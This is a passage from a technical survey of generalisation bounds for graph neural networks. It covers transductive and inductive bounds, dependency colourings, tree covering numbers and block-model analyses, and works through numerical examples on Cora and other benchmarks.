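The proof begins with the largest gap over all classifiers for a given split. A concentration inequality from El-Yaniv and Pechyony shows that this gap is unlikely to exceed its average over re-splits by more than ε. The transport argument then bounds the average. Since the maximum is over all classifiers, the result should contain the largest rate of change in the whole class, which is infinite if the class is unrestricted. The proof instead keeps the M_c of a single classifier.

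One can correct this error by fixing a limit L on the rate of change before drawing the labels. To avoid guessing L, one can prove the bound for L = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, giving each value a share of δ, and then use the smallest limit that the trained classifier satisfies. With 30% of Cora labelled and rates in the thousands, this increases ε from 0.051 to about 0.08 and at most doubles the rate in the first term.

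A more serious problem is that the proof holds the encoder fixed while re-splitting the nodes. This is valid only if training would have produced the same encoder from any other choice of labelled nodes. Chuang and colleagues state explicitly that their bound is for a fixed encoder.

As a counterexample, suppose n nodes all have the same topic, the classifier can choose between two topics, and half of the nodes are labelled. Training produces an encoder that maps every labelled node to the point 0 and every unlabelled node to the point 1. The margin for the correct topic is 1.1 at 0 and −0.1 at 1. With γ = 1, R_m^γ is 0 and the test error is 1, so the gap is 1.

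Suppose the nodes are re-split at random but their vectors stay the same. If a share p of the new labelled half is at the point 1, then so is a share 1 − p of the other half, and the Wasserstein distance is |2p − 1|. This averages about 0.8/√n, or 0.015 for a graph with as many nodes as Cora. M_c is 1.2, the imbalance term is 0 and ε is 0.047, so by the theorem the gap should be below 0.065 with 95% confidence, but it is 1 for every split.

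The estimate without test labels is even worse because it compares only the originally labelled nodes. These are all at the point 0, so the estimated distance is 0. Real training will rarely separate the two sets so completely, but an overfitted GNN could still pack the labelled nodes of each topic together more tightly than the unlabelled ones.

With the limit L in place, the bound holds for an encoder chosen without looking at the labels. SGC's repeated averaging qualifies if all the trained weights belong to the classifier. A GNN trained only on the features and links of the whole graph also qualifies. The guarantee covers all classifiers within the limit, however strongly the nodes depend on each other.

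### Ranking models and certifying a model

Rank correlation ignores scale. A formula that always gave a thousand times the true gap would have a perfect rank correlation but be useless as a guarantee. The computed value can certify a model only if it is a valid upper limit and falls below 1.

For SGC on Cora with γ = 1, the imbalance term and ε add up to 0.13. Even if the proof were correct and the one-layer model made no training errors, the weighted average of W_c would have to be below 0.87/440 = 0.002 for the bound to fall below 1, assuming M_c is 440 for every topic. For the 32-layer model, with M_c at 1,603, the average would have to be below 0.0005. Both limits are around a hundredth of the measured distances between nodes that the classifier assigns to different topics.

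Random sampling alone makes such small distances unlikely. An average topic on Cora has 387 papers. If a random 30% are labelled, the centres of the two groups typically differ by at least 9% of the topic's spread (the root-mean-square distance from its centre), and W_c cannot be smaller than the distance between the centres. If the spread is half of the 0.182 measured between topics, W_c is at least 0.008 and the first term is about 3.5. The bound is then vacuous, mostly because M_c is a maximum. Two nodes with nearly identical vectors but different margins can make M_c very large, and its measured values were 80 to 140 times the minimum required by Park and colleagues' inequality.

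They also prove a global bound that remains valid for a trained encoder:

R_u ≤ R_m^γ + (M/γ) · W(labelled nodes, unlabelled nodes).

The bound uses the actual split and holds with certainty. Because the test labels are unknown, M is the largest rate of change over all labelled nodes i, all unlabelled nodes j and every topic that j might have. This makes the bound vacuous in every case. Let r be R_m^γ, and let s be the shortest distance from a labelled node with margin above γ to an unlabelled node. The unlabelled node has a margin of 0 or less for at least one topic, so M is greater than γ/s. Any transport plan must move a share 1 − r of the mass a distance of at least s, so W is at least (1 − r)s. The right-hand side is therefore at least r + (1 − r) = 1.

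In its valid form, the global bound also ranks models poorly, with correlations from −0.72 to 0.87. When Park and colleagues replaced the maximum in M with the 90th percentile, the correlation reached 0.7 in 34 of 45 cases, but they point out that the result is no longer a strict upper bound. Chuang and colleagues found something similar with image classifiers. On one task, a valid upper limit on the rate of change scored 1.08 for predicting which networks generalise well, while an estimate from gradients at the training examples, which can be too low, scored 30.42.

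Held-out labels work far better for certification. With 812 labelled papers on Cora, one could train on 612 and hold out a random 200. With 95% confidence, the error on the 1,896 unlabelled papers would be at most 0.09 above the error on those 200, whatever the encoder had done to the training nodes.

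## Dependent nodes and prediction on new graphs

The bounds so far apply to the unlabelled nodes of one fixed graph, where only the choice of labelled nodes is random. If a model must handle new nodes or graphs, the features, links and labels are random too, and overlapping neighbourhoods become a problem again.

### Trees as independent samples

A GNN's output at a node depends only on that node's computation tree. The root is the node itself, each node's children are its neighbours, and the tree has one level below the root for each layer. In the five-paper example with two layers, the root of e's tree has one child, d, whose children are c and e again.

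In *Generalization and Representational Limits of Graph Neural Networks*, Garg and colleagues (2020) used these trees to study networks that classify whole graphs. Their network averages its predictions over all nodes, and this average equals the expected prediction for a tree picked at random from the graph. The Rademacher complexity of the network on m graphs is therefore at most its expected complexity on m trees, one from each graph. The trees are independent because the graphs are drawn independently.

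Up to logarithms, the resulting bound grows in proportion to the largest number of neighbours and at most linearly with the number of layers. It shrinks like 1/√m and doesn't depend on the number of nodes per graph. The mild dependence on depth comes from assuming an activation with bounded output, such as tanh, which rules out ReLU. The constants are so large that, with 16-dimensional node vectors and the norms and the margin set to 1, the complexity term falls below 1 only with about 20 million graphs.

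One cannot apply the same result to node prediction by counting the trees of m labelled nodes in one graph as m independent samples. Vasileiou and colleagues criticise Garg and colleagues, among others, for doing this. The criticism fits Verma and Zhang's stability bound, but not Garg and colleagues' theorem, which needs only the graphs to be independent. Vasileiou and colleagues' own survey lists that theorem under graph-level prediction.

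The shortcut fails badly when many trees share a node. For example, suppose every graph is a star with 50 leaves, and a fixed predictor is wrong on every leaf in the 30% of graphs where the hub has an unusual feature. Its true error on leaves is 0.3. In the other 70% of graphs it makes no mistakes, so Hoeffding's bound for 50 independent samples, at 95% confidence, would put its true error below 0.173. The bound is therefore wrong for 70% of graphs, although it should be wrong for at most 5%.

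The shortcut is safe if the trees share no nodes, the nodes' features are independent and each label depends only on its own tree. In a well-connected network, few sets of labelled nodes meet the first condition.

### Colouring the dependencies

A dependency graph records which samples may depend on each other. It has one vertex per sample, and if no edge joins two groups of samples, the groups must be independent. Its chromatic number χ is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the vertices so that no two neighbours share a colour. Samples of the same colour are therefore independent.

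Janson proved in 2004 that Hoeffding's bound survives with m replaced by m/χ. For a fixed predictor with losses between 0 and C,

R ≤ R_m + C √( χ ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

The proof is short when each colour has m/χ samples. The sum of all losses is the average over the colours of χ times each colour's sum. The exponential function is convex, so the exponential of this average is at most the average of the exponentials. Hoeffding's inequality applies within each colour, with exponent t²χ²(m/χ)C²/8 = χ · t²mC²/8, which is χ times the exponent for independent samples.

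After one layer, the only independent pairs among the five papers are a and e, and b and e. Papers a, b, c and d therefore need four different colours, and e can share a's colour. With χ = 4, the effective sample size is m/χ = 5/4, which is less than the 2 from keeping only a and e. Keeping only the largest colour class is never worse than colouring, because that class always contains at least m/χ samples.

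The table applies the formula to 140 labelled papers, with C = 1 and δ = 0.05. In the chain, each paper links to the next, so one layer makes papers up to two places apart dependent, and two layers extend this to four places.

| Arrangement of the 140 papers | Colours χ | Effective sample size | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 | 140 | 0.10 |
| Chain, one layer | 3 | 47 | 0.18 |
| Chain, two layers | 5 | 28 | 0.23 |
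| Seven groups of 20, all linked within a group | 20 | 7 | 0.46 |
| Star | 140 | 1 | 1.22 |

A dependency graph doesn't measure the strength of dependence. A correlation of 0.01 between two papers costs as much as a correlation of 1.

### Grouping nodes by their trees

Colouring deals with dependence between samples, but a trained predictor also depends on the samples. Vasileiou and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) handle this second dependence by dividing all possible nodes into groups with similar trees.

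The distance between two trees is defined by matching their nodes. First, children with all-zero features are added until every node above the lowest level has the same number of children in both trees. The nodes are then matched one to one, so that the roots match each other and the children of matched nodes match each other. The distance is the smallest total distance between matched feature vectors over all such matchings.

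In the five-paper example with one layer, the tree of e has root (0, 1) and child (0, 1), and the tree of d has the same root and children (1, 1) and (0, 1). Adding a second child, (0, 0), to the tree of e gives both roots two children. The best matching pairs the two (0, 1) children, which are at distance 0, and pairs (0, 0) with (1, 1), which are at distance √2, so the distance between the trees is about 1.41. Papers a and b have identical trees, so their distance is 0.

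The covering number at radius ε is the smallest number of trees that can be chosen so that every tree lies within ε of at least one chosen tree. For the five papers, it is 4 at radius 0, 3 at radius 1.41, 2 at radius 2.83 and 1 at radius 3.

This distance is useful because it bounds how much a GNN's output can change. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that, with a suitable weight on each level of the tree, the output changes by at most a constant times the tree distance (a Lipschitz condition). With two layers, the weights are 1, 2 and 1. The middle level has weight 2 because a neighbour's features can move to the root in either the first layer or the second. The constant contains the product of the layers' own Lipschitz constants, so it can grow exponentially with depth. The proof covers layers that sum over neighbours. Its condition on how the model combines node vectors into a final output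 excludes averaging and attention at that stage.

Pairing each group of trees with each possible label gives K cells, where K is the covering number times the number of labels. (In earlier sections, K was the number of layers.) Two nodes in the same cell have similar trees and the same label, so their losses differ by at most some ε', whatever weights training produces.

The training error can then differ from the expected loss for only two reasons. First, losses vary within a cell, which contributes at most ε'. Second, the share of training nodes in each cell can differ from the cell's true probability. The weights do not affect these shares, so the bound holds for any training algorithm.

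### The theorem for new graphs

Suppose that a model trains on m labelled nodes from several graphs, with dependence only between nodes of the same graph. Let D be the largest number of labelled nodes from a single graph. The dependency graph then has a fully connected block for each training graph, so D colours are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R − R_m| ≤ ε' + C √( 2D ( (K + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ) / m ),

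where R is the expected loss on nodes of new graphs from the same distribution. With pairs of nodes as the samples, the theorem also covers links.

If every graph supplies D nodes, m/D is the number of graphs. Labelling ten times as many nodes in the same graphs leaves this ratio unchanged, because m and D grow together. With a single training graph, m equals D, and for two topics the second term is at least 3.2 even if all trees fall in one group. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for training on one large graph and predicting on another.

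Uneven sampling can waste most of the data. Suppose 999 graphs supply one node each and one more graph supplies 186. Then m/D is 1,185/186, or about 6, even though keeping only one node from the large graph would leave 1,000 independent samples.

The size of K matters even more. If only ten kinds of tree could occur, with two labels, K would be 20, ε' could be 0, and about 3,500 graphs would bring the second term down to 0.1. But in general the covering number has to account for every tree that could occur, and it is infinite if degrees have no limit. For nodes with at most q neighbours and d features between −1 and 1, Vasileiou and colleagues bound the covering number by (3/ε)^(dQ), where Q is the number of nodes in a full tree.

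With one feature, two layers and four neighbours, Q is 21. At radius 0.5 the formula gives 6^21, or about 2 × 10^16, and the second term falls below 1 only with more than 6 × 10^16 graphs. A valid count by this method would be even larger, because the formula covers each of the 21 tree nodes to within ε but the distance adds up over all of them. The bound is useful only if real data occupy a small part of the space of trees.

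### The theorem for one fixed graph

For transductive prediction, Vasileiou and colleagues also assume uniform stability, with β now limiting the change in a prediction instead of a loss. Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|R_u − R_m| ≤ 2ε' + (1/√m + 1/√u) · C K √( 2(K + 1) ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ) ) + L β,

where L limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. Take m = 140, u = 2,568, C = 1 and δ = 0.05, and ignore the first and last terms. The factor in brackets is 0.104. For K = 2, the square root is 3.19 and the bound is 0.66. For K = 3, the square root is 3.40 and the bound is 0.104 × 3 × 3.40 = 1.06, so it is vacuous. A cell can't contain two labels, so Cora, with seven topics, needs at least seven cells, for which the bound is 3.0.

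The factor K in front of the root comes from adding up the fluctuations of each cell in a set separately, and it can be avoided. A sampled node is in at most one of those cells, so the set behaves like a single cell, and the ordinary bound for sampling without replacement applies.

The proof also has a gap. It compares the trained network's losses with an average over networks trained on other splits, but the cells limit only how much one network's losses vary, and the stability assumption covers a single swap rather than a completely different split.

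A direct comparison of R_u with R_m avoids both problems. Within a cell, the trained network's losses differ by at most ε' on labelled and unlabelled nodes alike. The rest of the gap is at most C times the largest difference, over all sets of cells, between the set's share of unlabelled nodes and its share of labelled nodes. There are 2^K such sets, all fixed before the draw. A union bound gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

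|R_u − R_m| ≤ ε' + C (n/u) √( (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

With the same numbers and K = 3, the second term is 0.14 instead of 1.06, and it stays below 1 up to K = 358. The bound needs no stability assumption, and it implies the published theorem whenever labelled nodes are in the minority. (If they are in the majority, exchanging the roles of m and u does the same.)

Even so, the number of cells has to stay small. With ten groups of trees for each of Cora's seven topics, there are 70 cells and the term is 0.45. Each paper has 1,433 word features, so ten groups would be very coarse and ε' would probably be large.

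### Few graphs or many

The inductive theorem predicts that a model should generalise better when its training nodes come from many graphs than when the same number come from a few. Vasileiou and colleagues tested this on PATTERN, a collection of 14,000 graphs with two node labels and an average of 119 nodes per graph. They trained a simplified GIN, a GNN that sums over neighbours, for 200 epochs on 120,000 nodes and measured its loss on 116,232 nodes from other graphs.

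One training set was sampled "graph by graph", using all the nodes in each graph before moving on to the next, and drew on roughly 1,000 graphs. Another was sampled "evenly", with at most nine nodes from each of more than 13,000 graphs. The gap was 1.55 for the first and 0.06 for the second. The remaining training sets fixed the number of graphs and were sampled in one of these two ways.

| Sampling | Graphs | D | Training loss | Test loss | Gap |
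|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph by graph | few | 186 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 1.55 |
| Graph by graph | 1,000 | 186 | 0.45 | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Graph by graph | 8,000 | 170 | 0.43 | 1.75 | 1.32 |
| Evenly | 1,000 | 120 | 1.59 | 1.52 | 0.07 |
| Evenly | 8,000 | 15 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 0.06 |
| Evenly | over 13,000 | 9 | 1.57 | 1.51 | 0.06 |

The gap is small in the last three rows mainly because the network failed to fit its training data. From the first row to the last, training loss rises from 0.25 to 1.57, while test loss falls only from 1.80 to 1.51. In the last row, training loss is higher than test loss, and the gap is the absolute difference. If these figures are average binary cross-entropy, as the paper's definition suggests, a model that always predicted a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, which is better than every test loss in the table.

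The gap also doesn't follow D. With even sampling, reducing D from 120 to 15 should shrink the second term by a factor of 2.8, but the gap barely changes. The two rows with 1,000 graphs both use an average of 120 nodes per graph, about as many as an average graph contains. Their training sets should therefore be very similar, yet the training losses are 0.45 and 1.59. Dependence between nodes can't explain that difference, which more likely comes from how the experiment sampled or processed the data.

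CLUSTER, a similar collection with six labels, gives better evidence that variety helps. Test loss fell from 0.80 with few graphs to 0.36 with many, although the 0.80 has a standard deviation of 0.32. But 1,000 graphs sampled graph by graph already gave most of the improvement, with a test loss of 0.39, even though D was 177, almost as high as the 190 for few graphs. The gap was also larger when D was 10 (0.10) than when D was 120 (0.06), which is the opposite of what the theorem suggests.

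The experiment supports the usual advice to collect labels from varied graphs. It doesn't confirm the role of D, because Vasileiou and colleagues did not calculate the covering number for either collection, so we can't compare these gaps with a value of the bound.

### Calculated bounds on random graphs

They did calculate their transductive bound for random graphs of 100 to 1,000 nodes. To build each graph, they linked each pair of nodes with probability p, then added random links to join the separate pieces. A node has label 1 if it lies on the longest of the shortest paths between pairs of nodes. Each entry below gives the bound, then the measured gap.

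| Nodes | p = 0.0005 | p = 0.001 | p = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.59 / 0.58 | 6.58 / 0.58 | 5.88 / 0.56 |
| 200 | 5.65 / 0.54 | 6.07 / 0.57 | 5.17 / 0.55 |
| 500 | 4.83 / 0.42 | 5.67 / 0.46 | 4.53 / 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 2.65 / 0.42 | 2.26 / 0.44 | 4.66 / 0.21 |

For p = 0.001, the bound falls from 6.58 to 2.26 as the graphs grow, and the gap falls from 0.58 to 0.44. The bound is between 5 and 12 times the gap. Vasileiou and colleagues attribute the trend to the structure of the larger graphs, which they regard as simpler when p is fixed, with a smaller covering number. But larger graphs also contain more nodes, and almost any bound shrinks with more samples.

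Changing p separates the two explanations better, but the results are mixed. With 200 or 500 nodes, both the bound and the gap rise from p = 0.0005 to 0.001, as predicted for a more complex graph, but both fall again at 0.002. With 1,000 nodes, going from 0.001 to 0.002 doubles the bound and halves the gap. In the smallest graphs, p hardly affects the structure. With 100 nodes and p = 0.001, the first step produces about five links, so nearly all the links come from joining the pieces.

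The calculation has two further weaknesses. First, Vasileiou and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant from a line lying above the observed points in a plot of output differences against tree distances. An unobserved pair of nodes could lie above that line, so the result isn't a strict bound. Second, in a separate test with 1,000 nodes, changing only the network's width moved the bound between 4.59 and 9.03, while the gap stayed between 0.19 and 0.24.

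More importantly, the networks were untrained and had random weights. An untrained network is a fixed predictor, and Hoeffding's bound already holds for fixed predictors without any cells or trees. The experiment therefore can't show whether the theorem describes what happens when a network learns from its labels.

### A new node in a growing graph

The theorem for new graphs requires many training graphs, but a social or citation network usually provides only one, which keeps growing. Tang and Liu (2025) study this case in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Graph Convolutional Networks on Inductive Node Classification*. A GCN trains on a graph of n labelled nodes, then predicts the label of a new node that joins the graph with random features, links and label. R is the expected loss on this new node, given the existing graph.

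For one layer, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average of R under the PAC-Bayes posterior is at most the average training error plus

3G (2 c_X c_W c_S L + C max(1, g)) √( (D_α + ln(2√(2n)/δ)) / (2n − 1) ) + C (t₁ + t₂ + t₃).

D_α is the Rényi divergence between posterior and prior, which becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. The constants c_X and c_W bound the features and weights, and L is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The constant c_S bounds the Frobenius norm of S, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. G and g measure how much changing one node alters the distribution of later nodes. For independent nodes, G is 1 and g is 0. Unlike a colouring, G and g reflect how strong the dependence is.

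The three remaining terms are distances between probability distributions, each between 0 and 1:

- t₁ measures how much the distribution of the new node's features and label differs from those of earlier nodes.
- t₂ measures how strongly each node depends on later ones.
- t₃ compares the new node's links with those of a node that copies the links of a random existing node.

If c_S, G, g and the divergence stay bounded as the graph grows, the first part shrinks like √(ln n / n). Tang and Liu treat c_S as a constant, but it grows on sparse graphs. If every node has four links, each row of S_sym has five entries of 1/5, so its squared norm is n/5 and cancels the n in the denominator. With independent nodes, no divergence, δ = 0.05 and all other constants equal to 1, the first part is 5.5 for a graph with as many nodes as Cora and 6.3 for one with a million. The first part can shrink only if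 almost all nodes gain more and more links as the graph grows.

For two layers, the bound contains the squared norm and an additional term proportional to the squared norm divided by n. S has no self-links in this version. Tang and Liu note that the additional term vanishes only if the squared norm grows more slowly than n. Their example of a network where it does not vanish has a few hubs linked to almost every other node, and few links among the remaining nodes. With four links per node, the additional term stays at 0.25, while the first part is about 156 at Cora's size and grows like √n.

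The other terms need not vanish either. Tang and Liu analyse a Markov chain, in which each node depends only on the one before it. Suppose there are seven equally likely node types, and each new node copies the previous node's type with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets a random one. In their bound for this case, the contributions of t₁ and t₂ total 0.34 however large the graph becomes.

t₃ is more demanding. It compares complete lists of links, so a new paper that cites a combination of papers matching no existing paper's links counts as entirely different. If nearly all new papers do this, t₃ is close to 1 and the bound is vacuous. In Tang and Liu's example, t₃ shrinks like 1/√n, but only because the new node copies an existing node's links with probability 1 − 1/√n.

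The proof also assumes that the new node's links are independent of its own features and label and those of existing nodes. A new paper on genetic algorithms would then be no more likely to cite papers on genetic algorithms than any others. Homophily is the main reason for using a GCN on a citation network, but this assumption removes it for the node that the model has to classify. Tang and Liu acknowledge that the assumption may limit the result and suggest studying links that depend on features in future work. Their main text reports no experiments, so there is no measured gap to compare with the bound.

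## How many labels are needed under a model of the graph

A theory can take homophily into account by assuming that a node's label influences both its features and its links. The simplest such model is the contextual stochastic block model. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, generate a graph of n nodes in three steps:

- Toss a fair coin for each node to put it in one of two groups. The group is the node's label.
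- Draw the node's d features from a Gaussian distribution around the group's mean, with variance 1/d for each feature.
- Link each pair of nodes independently, with probability p if they are in the same group and q if they are not.

The graph is homophilic if p > q, and the average degree D is about n(p + q)/2. Features and links are independent given the groups, so a node's neighbours provide evidence about its label beyond its own features. Because the model is fully specified, one can calculate the error itself rather than a bound that holds for every graph, but the results apply only to graphs that resemble the model.

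### What averaging does to the noise

In a graph of 1,000 nodes with p = 0.03 and q = 0.01, an average node has 15 neighbours in its own group and 5 in the other. If each group's mean lies one standard deviation of the noise from the midpoint between the two means, a rule that uses only a node's own features and splits at the midpoint is wrong 15.9% of the time.

Averaging the features of a node and its 20 neighbours reduces both the distance between the group means and the noise. Of these 21 nodes, 16 are in the node's own group and 5 are in the other, so the distance shrinks to (16 − 5)/21 = 0.52 of its former size. The noise shrinks more, by a factor of √21 = 4.6. Relative to the noise, the groups are now 2.4 times as far apart, and the error falls to 0.8%.

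In the block model, the number of neighbours varies, and some nodes happen to have many neighbours in the other group. Allowing for this raises the error to about 3.8%. Averaging can even increase the error. If each mean lies three standard deviations from the midpoint, a node's own features give an error of 0.13%, and averaging raises it to about 0.8%, because neighbours in the other group now cause more errors than noisy features do. Baranwal and colleagues also warn that averaging can do harm when the graph is noisy and the features are clean.

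Without the node itself, averaging over D neighbours multiplies the ratio of distance to noise by

λ = √D · (p − q)/(p + q).

λ, which stood for an eigenvalue in earlier sections, here measures how much the links reveal about the labels. It is negative for heterophilic graphs, and in the example it is 2.24.

### Separation with and without the graph

Baranwal and colleagues study when a flat boundary can put every labelled node on the correct side, which is a stricter requirement than a low error rate. The table gives the distance between the group means in standard deviations of the noise, and its results hold with probability approaching 1 as the number of features grows.

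| Input to the classifier | No flat boundary works | Some flat boundary works |
|---|---|---|
| Own features | distance below any fixed constant | distance well above √(ln d) |
| Averages over neighbours | distance below a constant divided by √D | distance well above (ln n)/√D |

The graph therefore reduces the required distance by a factor of roughly √D. The negative result for averages applies to a boundary that must work on many graphs at once.

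Baranwal and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a classifier trained by minimising cross-entropy on one graph, where a fixed share of each group has labels. When the classifier predicts on a new graph with the same feature distribution but possibly different values of n, p and q, the share of nodes it gets wrong tends to zero. The distribution-free theorem for new graphs could not provide a useful guarantee from a single training graph.

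However, the theorem needs large and fairly dense graphs, with D well above (ln n)² and n well above d ln d. Cora meets neither condition. Its average paper has four links, against a threshold of 62, and it has only 2,708 papers, against a threshold of about 10,400. The theorem also does not cover a growing graph with the number of labels fixed at 140, since it assumes that the number of labels grows in proportion to n.

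Learned neighbour weights don't automatically improve on plain averages. As Ayday and colleagues state these results in their review, a one-layer GAT is certain to recover all the labels only when the distance is well above √(ln n), and at that distance a linear classifier can do so without the graph. If the distance is far below √(ln n / D), the GAT misclassifies a constant fraction of the nodes. GAT computes its neighbour weights from the features, so weak features also produce poor neighbour weights. These results apply to networks with suitably chosen parameters, and don't show that training would find those parameters.

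### Exact errors and double descent

Most real problems are harder than those with near-perfect separation. *Homophily modulates double descent generalization in graph convolution networks* (Shi, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies block models in which the links and features carry only weak signals, so some error always remains. The predictor is a linear GCN, which multiplies AX by one learned weight per feature, fitted by least squares to labels of +1 and −1.

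Let F be the number of features, let μ measure how much the features reveal about the labels, and let n, m and F grow in fixed proportions. Without a penalty on large weights, and with more labels than features, the mean squared error on unlabelled nodes tends to

m/(m − F) · (n/F + μ) / (n/F + μ + λ²(1 + μ)).

The first factor depends only on the number of labels per feature, and the second on the strength of the two signals. The table uses 5,000 nodes, 1,000 features and μ = 1. Predicting 0 for every node would give an error of 1.

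| Labels m | λ = 0 | λ = 1 or −1 | λ = 3 or −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 11.0 | 8.25 | 2.75 |
| 1,500 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 2,500 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.42 |
| 4,000 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The model needs 11 labels per feature for the first factor to come within 10% of its limit. Cora has 1,433 features, so that would be 15,763 labels, almost six times the number of papers in the dataset.

The error rises sharply as the number of labels, m, approaches the number of weights, F. When the two are equal, only one set of weights fits the labels, and it usually contains huge values that amplify the noise. With fewer labels than weights, many sets of weights fit, and least squares can return the one with the smallest weights. The error is lower on both sides of the peak, a pattern called double descent, so extra labels make predictions worse over part of the range. With λ = 1, the model trained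 on 1,500 labels does worse than always predicting 0, which requires no labels.

A strong enough penalty on large weights removes the peak. Shi and colleagues found a clear peak on Cora with a one-layer linear network, in both squared error and accuracy. With two layers and ReLU, the error still peaked, but accuracy rose almost steadily with the number of labels. Texas, a small graph of university web pages, has 183 nodes and 1,703 features, so the number of labels m can never reach the number of features F. The one-layer network's accuracy on Texas fell almost steadily as labels were added.

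Shi and colleagues derive the formula using methods from statistical physics. They also rely on a conjecture that the limiting errors stay the same when suitable Gaussian numbers replace the random zeros and ones in A. The formula is therefore not fully proved, but their simulations with 5,000 nodes and an average degree of 30 agree closely with the predicted curves.

### Homophily, heterophily and self-loops

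The formula contains λ only as λ², so heterophily is as useful as homophily of the same strength. If neighbours tend to be in opposite groups, the weights change sign. The worst case is λ = 0, when links carry no information about the groups. The error is then at least 1 however informative the features are, because this version of the GCN uses only the neighbours' features, not the node's own.

Conversely, features can help even if they are pure noise. With μ = 0 and many labels per feature, the error approaches 1/(1 + λ²F/n), which is below 1 for any nonzero λ. Nodes in the same group draw their neighbours from the same pool, so each group has a random but consistent pattern in AX that the model can learn.

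Adding a node's own features to those of its neighbours breaks the symmetry between homophily and heterophily. It strengthens the signal under homophily, where the two point the same way, but under heterophily they point in opposite directions and partly cancel. In that case it is better to subtract the node's own features, which means replacing A + I with A + cI, where c is negative.

Shi and colleagues tested this on Chameleon and Squirrel, two heterophilic networks of Wikipedia pages. Compared with no self-loop, the best negative c raised a two-layer GCN's accuracy from 75.8% to 76.3% on Chameleon and from 67.2% to 68.6% on Squirrel. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation across data splits. The evidence against positive self-loops is more convincing, because removing them improved accuracy on both graphs.

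*Exact Generalisation Error Exposes Benchmarks Skew Graph Neural Networks Success (or Failure)* reports that adding links between different topics to Cora first reduced a GCN's accuracy, but that accuracy began to recover as heterophily became extreme. Making Squirrel more heterophilic also made it easier. GCNs therefore do worst when the mixture of labels among a node's neighbours does little to predict the node's own label, not simply when homophily is low.

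### Misalignment, which labels cannot cure

In the block model, links and features both follow from the same two groups, so they always agree about what matters. The same paper drops this assumption. It keeps the graph fixed and splits the target into patterns over the nodes, the eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix. A linear GNN gives each pattern some strength b in its output vectors, while the target contains the pattern with strength a. Let c be the variance of the label noise divided by m. After some algebra, the pattern's contribution to the expected squared error is

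(c b² + a c²) / (b + c)².

This is smallest when b = a. For a = 1 it gives the following values:

| Strength b in the GNN's vectors | Error with c = 0.1 | Error with ten times as many labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.275 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.096 | 0.010 |

The GNN does little harm by exaggerating a pattern, and if it weakens one, extra labels soon make up for it. But if it removes a pattern altogether, the error stays at 1 regardless of the number of labels. The misalignment score is the total strength of the removed patterns.

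An extreme example is a graph made of two copies of Cora with no links between them, where all papers in the first copy have one label and all those in the second have the other. Homophily is perfect, but if the papers keep their features, each paper and its twin have identical neighbourhoods, so any GCN gives them the same prediction and is right about exactly one of them. In the study's experiment, accuracy was no better than guessing. The GCN did well with random features, which carry no information about topics, presumably because they differ between the two copies.

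The formula relies on two strong assumptions. The features and the target must consist of the same patterns as the graph, and the labelled nodes must have the same feature covariance as the whole graph. The paper shows that the second assumption holds on average and that the resulting error vanishes for large graphs. Real graphs need not satisfy the first assumption.

The paper also calculated misalignment scores for six real graphs, using the labels as the target. Cora and Citeseer had low scores, and a GCN did well on them. On a Wikipedia graph with a high score, the GCN did poorly, and a model that placed each node's links and features side by side did better. The paper concludes that popular benchmarks favour graph convolution and hide its weaknesses.

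The conclusion is plausible, but the score depends partly on the number of features. On Cora, 1,433 random features would span 1,433 of 2,708 dimensions and leave only 47% of the labels' variation unexplained, even with no real alignment between features and labels. A fair comparison between graphs would need to correct for this. The score also does not capture every problem, since Squirrel and Chameleon are difficult for GCNs but did not have especially high scores.

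### Random labels and a non-linear readout

Chen, Donnat and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs using Graph Neural Networks*, allow the label to depend on the averaged features in a non-linear way. The graph is fixed, the features are independent between nodes, and each node reveals its label with probability π. The label is a number,

Y_i = φ( Σ_k θ_k (S^k X)_i ) + noise,

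where φ is an unknown smooth function and the θ_k weight the different numbers of averaging steps. The GNN has the same structure, with linear averaging layers followed by a deep ReLU network, the readout, that approximates φ. Its error R is the expected squared error over all nodes when the same graph receives a fresh set of features. This is yet another meaning of "inductive", because the features are new but the graph is not.

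Their main theorem is an oracle inequality, which compares the trained model with the best one in its class. Up to constant factors and some smaller terms,

R ≤ A + Δ/π + r² F² (ln N) / (nπ).

- A is the smallest error that any network in the class can achieve.
- Δ is the amount by which training misses the lowest possible training loss. Chen and colleagues divide the training loss by n, so Δ/π converts it to a loss per labelled node.
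- N is a covering number for the class of networks, and F limits the size of the outputs.
- r is the receptive-field size. Each node's loss depends on the features of at most r nodes, and each node's features affect at most r losses.

The expected number of labels is nπ, so the last term shrinks like 1/m, faster than the 1/√m of most distribution-free bounds. The factor r² comes from a colouring argument: each loss overlaps with at most r(r − 1) others, so r² colours are enough. This can be more than necessary. On a ring with one averaging step, r is 3 and r² is 9, but three colours are enough if n is a multiple of three.

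A larger readout network reduces A but increases N. If φ has smoothness α and depends on t variables, a well-chosen size gives an error of order

(r² (ln n)³ / π) · n^(−2α/(2α + t)).

For α = 1/2 and t = 1, the last factor is 1/√n. For α = 2 and t = 10, it is n^(−0.29), so halving it takes about 11 times as many nodes. If φ depended on all of Cora's 1,433 word features at once, the exponent would be −0.003 and the guarantee would be useless. The theorem avoids this only if φ is built from functions of a few variables each.

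The constant is unknown, but even if it were 1, the bound would be useless at Cora's scale. With 2,708 nodes, four neighbours each and two averaging steps, r can be 17. For 140 labels and an exponent of −1/2, the formula gives about 53,000, in units where the label noise has variance 1. The theorem describes how the error scales but doesn't guarantee that a particular model is accurate.

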